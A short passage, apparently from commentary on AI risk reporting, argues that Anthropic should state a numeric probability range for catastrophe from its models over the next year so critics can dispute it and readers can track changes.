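Even a very wide range would help. If Anthropic wrote that the chance of a catastrophe from these models over the next year was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, critics could dispute either end, and readers of the next report could see whether the estimate behind "low" had changed.
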